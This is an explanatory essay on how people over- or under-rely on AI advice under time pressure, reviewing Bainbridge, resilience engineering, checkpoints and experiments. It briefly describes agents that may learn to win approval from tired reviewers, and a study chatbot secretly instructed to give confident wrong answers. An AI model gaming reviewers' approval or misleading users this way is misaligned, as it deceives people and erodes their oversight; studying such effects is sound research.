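# Protocols and ethical design for human decisions made with AI in a crisis

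## What are resilience protocols, and which failures are they meant to prevent?

A resilience protocol is an organisational rule or routine meant to keep people exercising judgement when a crisis or a machine error disrupts normal operation. Such protocols matter most in high-tempo domains such as emergency medicine, aviation and air defence, where people must decide in seconds or minutes and errors can do serious harm. People in these jobs often use a decision-support system, which is software that recommends, ranks or warns but leaves the formal decision to a person. The protocols include checklists, second reviewers and regular practice without the software. They are all meant to prevent the person who formally decides from losing the ability to decide well.

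A duty officer is working the night shift at an air-defence post, where software classifies radar tracks as civilian, friendly or hostile. It labels a new track hostile and recommends engaging it, and she has 60 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. A nurse using a triage program, or an engineer supervising an AI system that is about to change a live database, faces the same kind of decision.

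Suppose the track is an airliner with a faulty transponder. An officer who accepts the recommendation makes a commission error because she acts on wrong automated advice. If the software instead fails to flag a hostile aircraft, and she overlooks it because no warning appeared, she makes an omission error. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits the term to Mosier and Skitka.

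An error made while using software doesn't always show bias, since the officer might have mistaken the airliner for an attacker without it. In a 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues therefore proposed counting negative consultations, cases in which wrong advice changes a correct human judgement to a wrong one, and *Stuck on Suggestions* follows them on this point. The count excludes people who were mistaken from the start. It also requires a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice, which exists only if somebody asks for it.

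Automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, develops more slowly. After two hundred quiet nights, the officer no longer compares the software's labels with the raw radar picture. This makes omission errors more likely and leaves her with less information for questioning a wrong recommendation.

Researchers who study AI advice more often speak of reliance. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice and underreliance is rejecting right advice, so an officer who dismisses a correct warning has also failed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review ways of measuring reliance and insist on distinguishing a low error rate from good judgement of the advice. If the software is right 95 times in 100, an officer who accepts everything makes only five errors and looks competent. But she hasn't separated right advice from wrong, and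 the organisation put her there to catch those five errors. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A protocol that only makes people more suspicious can lower overreliance but raise underreliance by as much.

To tell the difference, the officer needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. She sees the track's height and speed, knows that a scheduled flight is running late on that route, and can estimate where the aircraft will be in two minutes.

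### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why people in her position lose that awareness. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that he could not think how to automate. The operators' two remaining duties are usually to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

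Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with automation is now called deskilling. A process that needs a manual takeover probably has something wrong with it, so a deskilled operator has to take over when the process requires more skill than usual.

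Knowledge also decays without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

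She also notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed that time to form predictions and half-made decisions. An operator who has to act quickly without this preparation can act only on minimum information. If the officer was not following the air picture before the alarm, 60 seconds is probably not enough time to understand it.

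Telling the operator to watch more closely does not help much. Vigilance studies, which Bainbridge traces to Mackworth (1950), found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants use automatic alarms for that reason, but someone must notice when an alarm is not working. Managers have tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

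Organisations install a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it does. If the computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and faster, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when human judgement was inadequate to begin with. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators, because daily work provides no practice.

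Bainbridge's founding text on the subject recommends human takeover for only some failures, and its remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. She also suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift.

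*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that draws on other people's studies, which vary in strength, and on plants its author knew. Some of its points apply less to decision support than others. The duty officer does not steer anything, so the decay of manual control matters less to her than to a pilot, but the points about awareness and checking apply in full. Aviation has cases that fit the whole sequence. *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, by Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues, cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The paper connects the accident with a period free of major incidents in European commercial aviation, with icing of the airspeed sensors whose danger the industry had underestimated, and with crews' weakness in handling a disconnected autopilot. One accident can illustrate the argument but cannot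 show how the flight would have ended with a crew that had practised more.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's point to the remedies. They define an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse, and they see this risk in training, procedures and design as well as in automation. A resilience protocol is a procedure, so it carries the same risk. For example, if the officer has learned to click away a confirmation box, it takes up some of her 60 seconds and records a check that never happened.

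### What resilience engineering adds

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research in which Erik Hollnagel is a central figure, looks at the organisation around Bainbridge's operator. *RAG*, the epilogue to the book *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, defines resilience as the ability of a system to adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance so that it can sustain required operations. *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience* summarises the four potentials into which Hollnagel divides this ability: anticipating (knowing what to expect), monitoring (knowing what to look for), responding (knowing what to do) and learning (knowing what has happened). *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare* gives examples from the pandemic, when monitoring meant tracking case counts and free intensive-care beds, and responding meant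 activating a plan or reorganising services to create capacity. At the air-defence post, anticipating might mean working out which airliners the software is likely to mislabel, and learning would mean reviewing last month's rejected recommendations. Weakness in one potential weakens the others, since a post that does not monitor the software's errors has nothing to learn from and will respond late.

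*RAG* holds that nobody can measure resilience by counting accidents, because resilience is something a system does. Ten years without a wrongful engagement may reflect good routines or an absence of hard cases. Hollnagel instead uses a questionnaire on the four abilities. According to *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, the answers serve as proxy measures, which researchers usually use to track one organisation over time and seldom to compare organisations. This is helpful to a manager, but it does not estimate how many errors a given rule prevents.

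### Six families of practice

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply these older ideas to the supervision of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task with little human involvement. They argue that Bainbridge's irony has returned, because supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. They also describe a feedback loop that process plants did not have. Developers often train and evaluate agents on user signals, including approvals. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently, and if developers count that approval as success, the next version of the agent may be better at producing work that tired reviewers approve. In response, the paper collects six families of mechanisms, most of which also apply to the duty officer.

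Strategic friction makes the user do some mental work before or alongside the machine. It includes decision checkpoints, where work stops until a person completes a specified check, and cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in an interface or procedure that make the user think before accepting advice. One example is pre-commitment, in which the officer enters her own classification of the track before the screen shows the software's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, where seeing another opinion first pulls the user's own judgement toward it. Pre-commitment also records the first judgements needed to count negative consultations, but it takes up part of the 60 seconds.

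Decision design determines which actions need human approval. Users who face a long run of approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, so needless prompts make them less careful with the necessary ones. The main example of decision design is bounded autonomy, a rule fixed in advance on what a system may do without human approval. Under such a rule, the software may relabel tracks and alert neighbouring posts by itself, but an officer must approve any engagement. People therefore make some of the judgements before the crisis, when they set the rule.

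In behavioural monitoring, an organisation watches for reviewers whose review times fall while their approval rate stays the same, or plants known errors or targets in the work to see whether they catch them. A supervisor might insert a mislabelled track during a quiet night. If the officer accepts the label, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a rotation or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure because operators would then stop trusting the system. She was discussing a way to maintain attention, not a way to measure it, and her objection may not apply to test cases that are planted rarely enough, though how rarely would have to be measured. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that the practice is workplace surveillance, that managers can reuse the data in performance reviews, and that reviewers who know which number counts can improve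 it without reviewing any better.

Training and exercises include regular work without the machine, the same practice as Bainbridge's spell of hands-on control. The officer classifies tracks unaided for part of a shift. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this not only benefits her own skill but also guards against a time when nobody left in the organisation understands the work well enough to oversee it.

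Workload and scheduling protocols address fatigue through enforced breaks and shared shifts. The most specific measure is rotation, in which people move between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. If vigilance declines after about half an hour, as the vigilance studies suggest, an officer assigned to watch a quiet screen alone for eight hours will be less alert for most of the shift, so the roster itself can weaken the response to an alarm.

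Finally, role design concerns who checks the output and what they stand to gain. The reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the output is accepted. If headquarters ranks posts by the number of tracks they clear in an hour, for example, the officer has a reason to accept the output that is unrelated to the track itself, and no interface will remove that incentive.

Of these practices, only friction and the rules on sign-off operate during the minute the officer has to decide. Planted cases, unaided practice, rotation and the separation of roles operate before or after it, so they are easier to fit into work where decisions must be made quickly. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that breaks, rotations and audits keep working as the reviewer's judgement declines, because they do not depend on that judgement at the moment of decision.

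The claim is reasonable but untested. It comes from a position paper that collects mechanisms from earlier research and adds a few new ones, such as tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, but runs no experiments on any of them. The paper's chart of mechanisms against goals has a tick wherever the text describes at least one relevant solution, so a tick isn't evidence that the solution works. The paper presents the scheme as an organising device and "not a definitive taxonomy". It also advises organisations to apply several mechanisms together, which may well be wise but will make it harder to find out which of them helped.

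Mitchell and colleagues argue that resilience protocols would still be needed even if clearer explanations and fuller logs showed people more of what the machine is doing. In their view, an explanation only helps a reader who still has the attention and knowledge to examine it, and it can be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment. Better displays also do nothing about a session that has gone on too long. The argument seems sound, but it shows only that organisational rules are needed, not that these particular rules are enough.

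### Proposals, case studies and controlled trials

Support for practices of this kind comes in three grades, which writers often fail to distinguish. The weakest is the proposal, in which an author argues from concepts and examples that a practice ought to work. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* introduces a Human Authority Index with three dimensions (decision clarity, cognitive sustainability and psychosocial safety) and supports it with conceptual analysis and scenarios informed by industry. Torsi and colleagues also describe their paper as a conceptual framework. Their worked example is CODA, an air traffic control system still under development that uses the controller's neurophysiological signals to predict workload and takes over tasks accordingly. Preliminary simulations showed encouraging results, with lower perceived workload in dense traffic and better conflict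 detection times, but neither result shows whether controllers would reject a wrong suggestion.

*Rethinking Business Continuity* (lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini, 2025) reports case studies of ten Italian firms, in sectors such as energy, health, logistics and finance, that used AI tools in crises between 2020 and 2024. The researchers interviewed staff and read internal documents over eight months, and in three firms they also observed simulations or reviews and analysed user logs. Emergency staff at a healthcare firm routinely changed the AI's triage recommendations to allow for patient inflow and ethical considerations. Operators at an energy firm overrode forecasts that had put peak demand too low. In two other firms, blind trust in AI dashboards during cybersecurity and logistics crises delayed human intervention and slowed recovery. A utility sent out too few people in a flood because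 its model's training data lacked recent topography, and no unit was accountable for the mistake.

Several of the firms had adopted practices from the families above. Three required both human and system sign-off for any high-impact AI decision, and a bank trained its continuity staff to "challenge the model" under stress scenarios. lo Conte and colleagues conclude that firms cope better when people question the machine and the organisation backs them. They cannot show that the sign-off rule or the training had this effect, because they had no comparison group and measured no error rates. Two of the three firms with the sign-off rule were also the ones whose staff were already overriding the AI, so the rule may have made people more critical, or people who were already critical may have introduced it. The study does provide detail that an experiment would miss, such as staff keeping quiet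 because they feared blame for questioning the system.

Separating a protocol's effect from that of company culture requires a controlled trial, in which some people work with the protocol and others without it, on cases where the researchers know the right answer. Such trials have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that interventions meant to improve reliance improved it in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and the settings the review counts are education, business and leisure, which are very different from an air-defence post.

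Whether a study finds automation bias depends a good deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, the participants were experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine that did used paid online workers, who judged matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier experiments may have arisen because participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

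An experiment with specialists suggests that explanation is incomplete. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The system was simulated and the researchers set its error rate, so the results show how strongly wrong advice can influence a specialist, but not how often it does so in a working clinic.

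## Does time pressure make people follow wrong advice more often?

Many writers on automation bias would expect the duty officer to accept more of the software's mistakes with 60 seconds to decide than with ten minutes. In their 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues list time pressure among the causes of the bias, reasoning that hurry adds to mental load and so makes people rely on the machine. In two 2026 experiments where the advice was sometimes wrong, a time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. But in one, hurried people gave all advice more weight, and in the other, they found the right answer less often, whatever the AI had told them.

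### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice. This is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer first puts the chance that a track is hostile at 40 per cent, the software puts it at 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the software's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she moves away from the software's estimate, to 30, the weight is −0.5. The formula is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

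*Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach and colleagues, cites findings that people move on average about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice, and that general practitioners who saw an AI's estimate of cancer risk moved about 54 per cent. Moving about halfway is generally sensible if the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate. The officer's weight is 0.5 whether the software's 60 was right or wrong, so it measures how much the advice influenced the officer, not whether following it was a mistake.

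Acceptance rates have a similar weakness, because they count right and wrong advice together. Counting only the wrong recommendations is better, but it can still overstate how often the software misled someone. Suppose ten recommendations are wrong and the officer accepts eight of them. If she had already made the same mistake in five of those eight cases, the software misled her in only the other three, which are called negative consultations. A fair account also includes positive consultations, in which right advice corrects a wrong first judgement.

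### A ten-second limit for pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with pathology samples. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and just over half of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI system's prediction. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working cell detector, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

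The percentage matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA in the sample, and an overestimate can cause a false negative. The researchers set the threshold at 25 per cent and counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the same side as the reference value. In 560 judgements made with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 of these cases, they corrected a mistake by following correct advice. In the other 38, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, which amounts to about 7 per cent of all aided judgements. Goddard's review found rates of 6 to 11 per cent in other medical fields.

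This rate was the same with and without the time limit, at 19 negative consultations in 280 judgements each. With so few cases, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction, according to a rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent. The pathologists' unaided estimates were also less accurate under the limit, which may have left fewer right judgements for the AI to overturn and so hidden an effect of time pressure. The 7 per cent also includes cases in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone, so the chance that a wrong prediction overturns a right judgement must be higher.

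The errors were larger under time pressure, however. In the negative consultations, the final estimate missed the reference value by 19.4 percentage points on average without the countdown and by 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, though not more frequent. They report these averages without a significance test, and the errors varied so much within each group of 19 that chance could easily produce a gap of eight points.

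The evidence that hurried pathologists relied more on the AI is firmer. The researchers used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. This version ignores direction, so an officer who moved from 40 to 30 when the software's estimate was 60 would score 0.25, as if she had taken some of the advice. But a regression that accounts for direction gave similar results. The weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the pathologist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

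The pathologists were more accurate overall with the AI. Working alone, they missed the reference value by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. Accuracy improved even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29, because a switch depends on whether an estimate crosses a threshold, not on how far it moves. An estimate that moves from 60 to 45 when the true value is 40 becomes much more accurate without crossing a threshold, while a small move from 24 to 27 can cross one and may alter the patient's treatment.

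The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image two weeks apart. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that a countdown is an imperfect substitute for the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave members of the public and visitors to a university laboratory seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which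 had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no chatbot. The others opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while people with it answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. The experiment did not record first answers, so nobody can count negative consultations, but the drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent shows the net damage from wrong advice. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77.0 against 65.3 on a scale of 100), although about half of its answers were wrong.

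The second experiment added the time limit. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and the rest had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question, which served as a baseline. The "frequent users" in the table opened the chatbot at least twice.

| Second experiment of Shaw and Nave | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, after opening the chatbot | 80.3% | 67.4% |
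| Followed wrong advice, after opening the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct on the question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users correct when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users correct when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People with a time limit accepted wrong advice about as often as people without one. They followed right advice less often, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not differ significantly. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered questions as wrong, so some of the lower figures may be due to people running out of time rather than distrusting the chatbot.

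The time limit and wrong advice each made correct answers less likely, but the time limit did not make wrong advice more harmful. When the chatbot was wrong, frequent users' odds of answering correctly were about a quarter of people's odds on the baseline question (0.25 times without the time limit and 0.28 times with it). Accurate advice protected people against the time pressure. Under the time limit, people who rarely or never opened the chatbot got 34.0 per cent right, and frequent users with an accurate chatbot did far better. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so these groups may have differed in other ways too.

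Some press accounts nevertheless report that the deadline made people defer to the AI more readily. The acceptance rates in the preprint (version of 11 January 2026) do not show this. The claim may come from a separate analysis in which Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments and looked only at cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They call it "cognitive surrender" when the person followed the wrong answer, and "cognitive offloading" when the person rejected it and answered correctly. Time pressure multiplied the odds of surrender over offloading by 3.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

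That ratio can rise without any increase in deference, because it also rises when fewer people correct the chatbot successfully. This accounts for most of the change. Under time pressure, successful corrections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent of cases. Cases in which people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. The data also don't fully support the labels, because someone who checked the chatbot's reasoning carefully and found it convincing is counted as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it.

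This would mean that a shorter deadline is dangerous for the duty officer even if it doesn't make her more trusting. She may sense that the hostile label is wrong but not have time to work out what the track is.

### Time before and after the advice

Earlier findings conflict. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues report that Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the task or the setting. It may also depend on which part of the decision people have less time for.

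*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, including one by Cao and colleagues (2023) that separately varied how long people could look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. With less time to decide, people stayed closer to the suggestion. With more time to look beforehand, they trusted their own judgement more. A 60-second limit could therefore have quite different effects at two air-defence posts if one officer studies the track for 50 seconds before the label appears and the other sees the label at once.

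*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, compared showing people advice before they had made their own decision with showing it only afterwards, and measured both speed and accuracy. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster, and in some conditions they were no less accurate. Overreliance on advice shown afterwards rose marginally under time pressure, but Swaroop and colleagues caution that this result probably depends on how much pressure people felt in each phase of the decision. A forced pause before the advice also takes time, so its value cannot be judged from accuracy alone.

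Time pressure can also change how much of the work people hand over to AI, which acceptance rates don't measure when a task has many steps. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools of their choice. They used screen and keyboard recordings to list the steps each developer took, and estimated how many steps the same work would have needed without AI. The score is the share of steps saved, so a developer who took six steps where an unaided person would need ten scores 0.4. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, a significant difference. Developers also kept a larger share of the AI-written code with one hour, 15 per cent against 5, but this difference was not significant.

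These results support the idea that people in a hurry delegate more, but they are not quite independent evidence for it, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the experiment to check that their new score could detect the increase. Delegation is also not the same as error. Developers with higher scores generally understood their own program less well afterwards, but some who delegated a lot understood it well, apparently because they used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

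### Difficulty of checking, mental load and expertise

If time pressure alone does not explain why people accept much more wrong advice in some studies than in others, the difficulty of checking the advice may. Romeo and Conti report that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera linked undue trust in automation to how hard its output is to check, and found the bias even in people who had only one task. If this explanation is right, a time limit should matter most when it prevents a check that people would otherwise have made.

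The two experiments from 2026 fit this idea reasonably well, although neither was designed to test it. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance because counting them takes too long, so a ten-second limit may not have taken away much checking. Anyone with enough time can work through the arithmetic in a reasoning puzzle, and there the limit sharply reduced correct answers. In the study by Cao and colleagues, people resisted the AI's suggestions better on spatial reasoning and similar logical tasks, even with little time. In an experiment on selecting job applicants by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), also in the review, participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Warning them that the AI could err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not.

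The evidence on mental load is less consistent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, by Ziadeh and Knoche, cites studies in which people depended more on AI as the number of variables in a problem rose from four to eight to twelve. Romeo and Conti also describe brain recordings that link harder decisions, and the workload they bring, to overreliance. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that tested for this effect and did not find it. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but participants missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. Neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed how often they made these mistakes. If load were the main cause of automation bias, interruptions should have made it worse.

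Motivation may matter more than load, at least in laboratory studies. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some support to Ziadeh and Knoche's view that people review advice poorly when they have no incentive to do it well. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after every question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6), which suggests that they were better at telling right advice from wrong and not just more suspicious of all advice.

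The experiment introduced rewards and feedback together, so it cannot show which of them helped. It also had no time limit. An air-defence officer rarely learns within seconds whether she judged a track correctly, although planted test cases could give her that feedback. Even with these advantages, people accepted wrong advice in more than half of the cases in which they consulted the chatbot.

Professionals doing their own work have both motivation and knowledge. Ziadeh and Knoche found three studies that reported automation bias among specialists on realistic tasks, but the evidence was much weaker than in studies of lay people. Some experiments that Romeo and Conti describe are more worrying. Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 physicians to interpret electrocardiograms, sometimes with a wrong automated diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85 to 42 per cent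 among cardiology fellows and from about 86 to 27 per cent among the other physicians. The two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so the fellows were better at resisting bad advice. In a study of wound care with 210 nurses and physicians, those with specific training and better initial diagnoses were also less likely to agree with a mistaken AI.

People can think poorly of AI advice and still follow it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated diagnostic advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, yet relied on it anyway. Senior people in other fields can also trust AI advice too much. Keding and Meissner (2021) studied 150 senior executives deciding on research investments and found that AI advice improved their decisions but also led them to overestimate how reliable the advice was.

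Among the pathologists, each step up in experience bracket (under five years, five to ten, and so on) was associated with a reduction of 0.06 in the weight they gave the AI. Across the full range, the reduction was about 0.18, compared with an average weight of roughly 0.5. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when working with it relied on it more. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, giving the AI less weight means relying less on its right advice as well as its wrong advice. An air-defence post that gives its night shifts to its most experienced officers can expect them to accept fewer of the software's mistakes, but it should also count how many correct warnings they dismiss.

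## Do decision checkpoints and forced pauses catch the machine's errors?

Checkpoints help people catch some of the machine's errors. In the experiment that brought cognitive forcing functions into research on AI advice, people with a checkpoint followed wrong suggestions 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people without one. But they made no more correct decisions overall. Later tests have found weaker or less consistent effects, and very few researchers have tested checkpoints under a deadline.

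### Five kinds of checkpoint

Before AI researchers used forcing functions, hospitals tried them to reduce diagnostic errors, with checklists, short time-outs before a diagnosis, and rules that make a doctor exclude an alternative first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They explain it with dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by fast, automatic shortcuts and only some by slow, effortful analysis. On this account, people rarely weigh each piece of AI advice, and instead follow or ignore it based on their general impression of how good the AI is. A forcing function interrupts this shortcut at the moment of decision. Adding explanations doesn't help much, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

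Pre-commitment works against anchoring. If the duty officer has already entered "civilian" when the software shows "hostile", she has her own judgement to compare with the label. Delayed advice has the same purpose, but it only withholds the label for a fixed time. The officer doesn't have to enter anything, and she might not use the delay to form a view.

With advice on request, the software shows its label only when the officer presses a button. This is partly a remedy for underreliance, since Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their first idea. The design suits recommendations better than warnings, because an officer who has overlooked a threat doesn't know to ask about it. It could therefore increase omission errors.

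Another checkpoint requires the officer to name a fact that would make her reject "hostile" before she can accept it, such as a flight plan that matches the track. This is meant to counter the habit of looking only for supporting evidence once one has an answer.

Explicit verification comes immediately before an irreversible action. The officer cannot authorise an engagement until she has compared the track with the list of civil flights and entered what she found. The check has to concern a particular fact, because an "Are you sure?" box needs only a click, and she has usually made up her mind by the time she sees it.

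### Two checkpoints in sixty seconds

Suppose the air-defence post adopts pre-commitment, with these illustrative times. The track appears at second 0 without a label. The officer spends 20 seconds on its height, speed and route, and 5 seconds entering "civilian". At second 25 the software shows its own label, "hostile". She has 35 seconds left to find out why the two judgements differ, and she already knows the main facts about the track. If the labels had matched, she could have confirmed hers at once, with about half a minute to spare.

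Pre-commitment adds only 5 of those 25 seconds, because a conscientious officer would have spent the other 20 looking at the track anyway. It mostly changes the order of her work.

Now suppose the post instead holds the label back for 30 seconds, the delay that Buçinca and colleagues used. The same officer looks at the track for 20 seconds and then has nothing to do for ten. A slower colleague who is still checking the route at second 30 gets the label before he has formed a view. The wait takes half the minute however easy or hard the case is, and an officer can comply with the rule without looking at the track. Pre-commitment at least leaves a record, so a supervisor can find out if an officer's entries are no better than guesses.

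Both designs also hold back a correct warning for as long as a wrong one.

### The experiment with photographs of meals

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly picked ingredients that were not in the picture. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so someone who guessed would get the first right about one time in ten and both right about one time in a hundred.

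The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the questions, where it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. The experiment compared six versions of the task. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three each had a different checkpoint. Participants saw the suggestion and explanation only on request, only after making their own choice, or only after a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image. Each participant answered twelve scored questions in each of two randomly chosen versions.

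The table gives the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | AI without a checkpoint | AI with a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a checkpoint found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people without one. But they still did much worse on the same questions than people who had no AI. The gain was smaller on the stricter measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Correct answers on the AI's errors rose from 3 to 9 per cent, and the fall in agreement with the AI, from 30 to 26 per cent, was not statistically significant.

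In the first row of the table, people improved by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong but by only one point overall, so they must have done slightly worse on the rest. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent. Buçinca and colleagues do not report this comparison, and the calculation is too rough to count as a finding. But a drop is what we would expect if a checkpoint makes people rely less on the AI's advice, whether it is good or bad.

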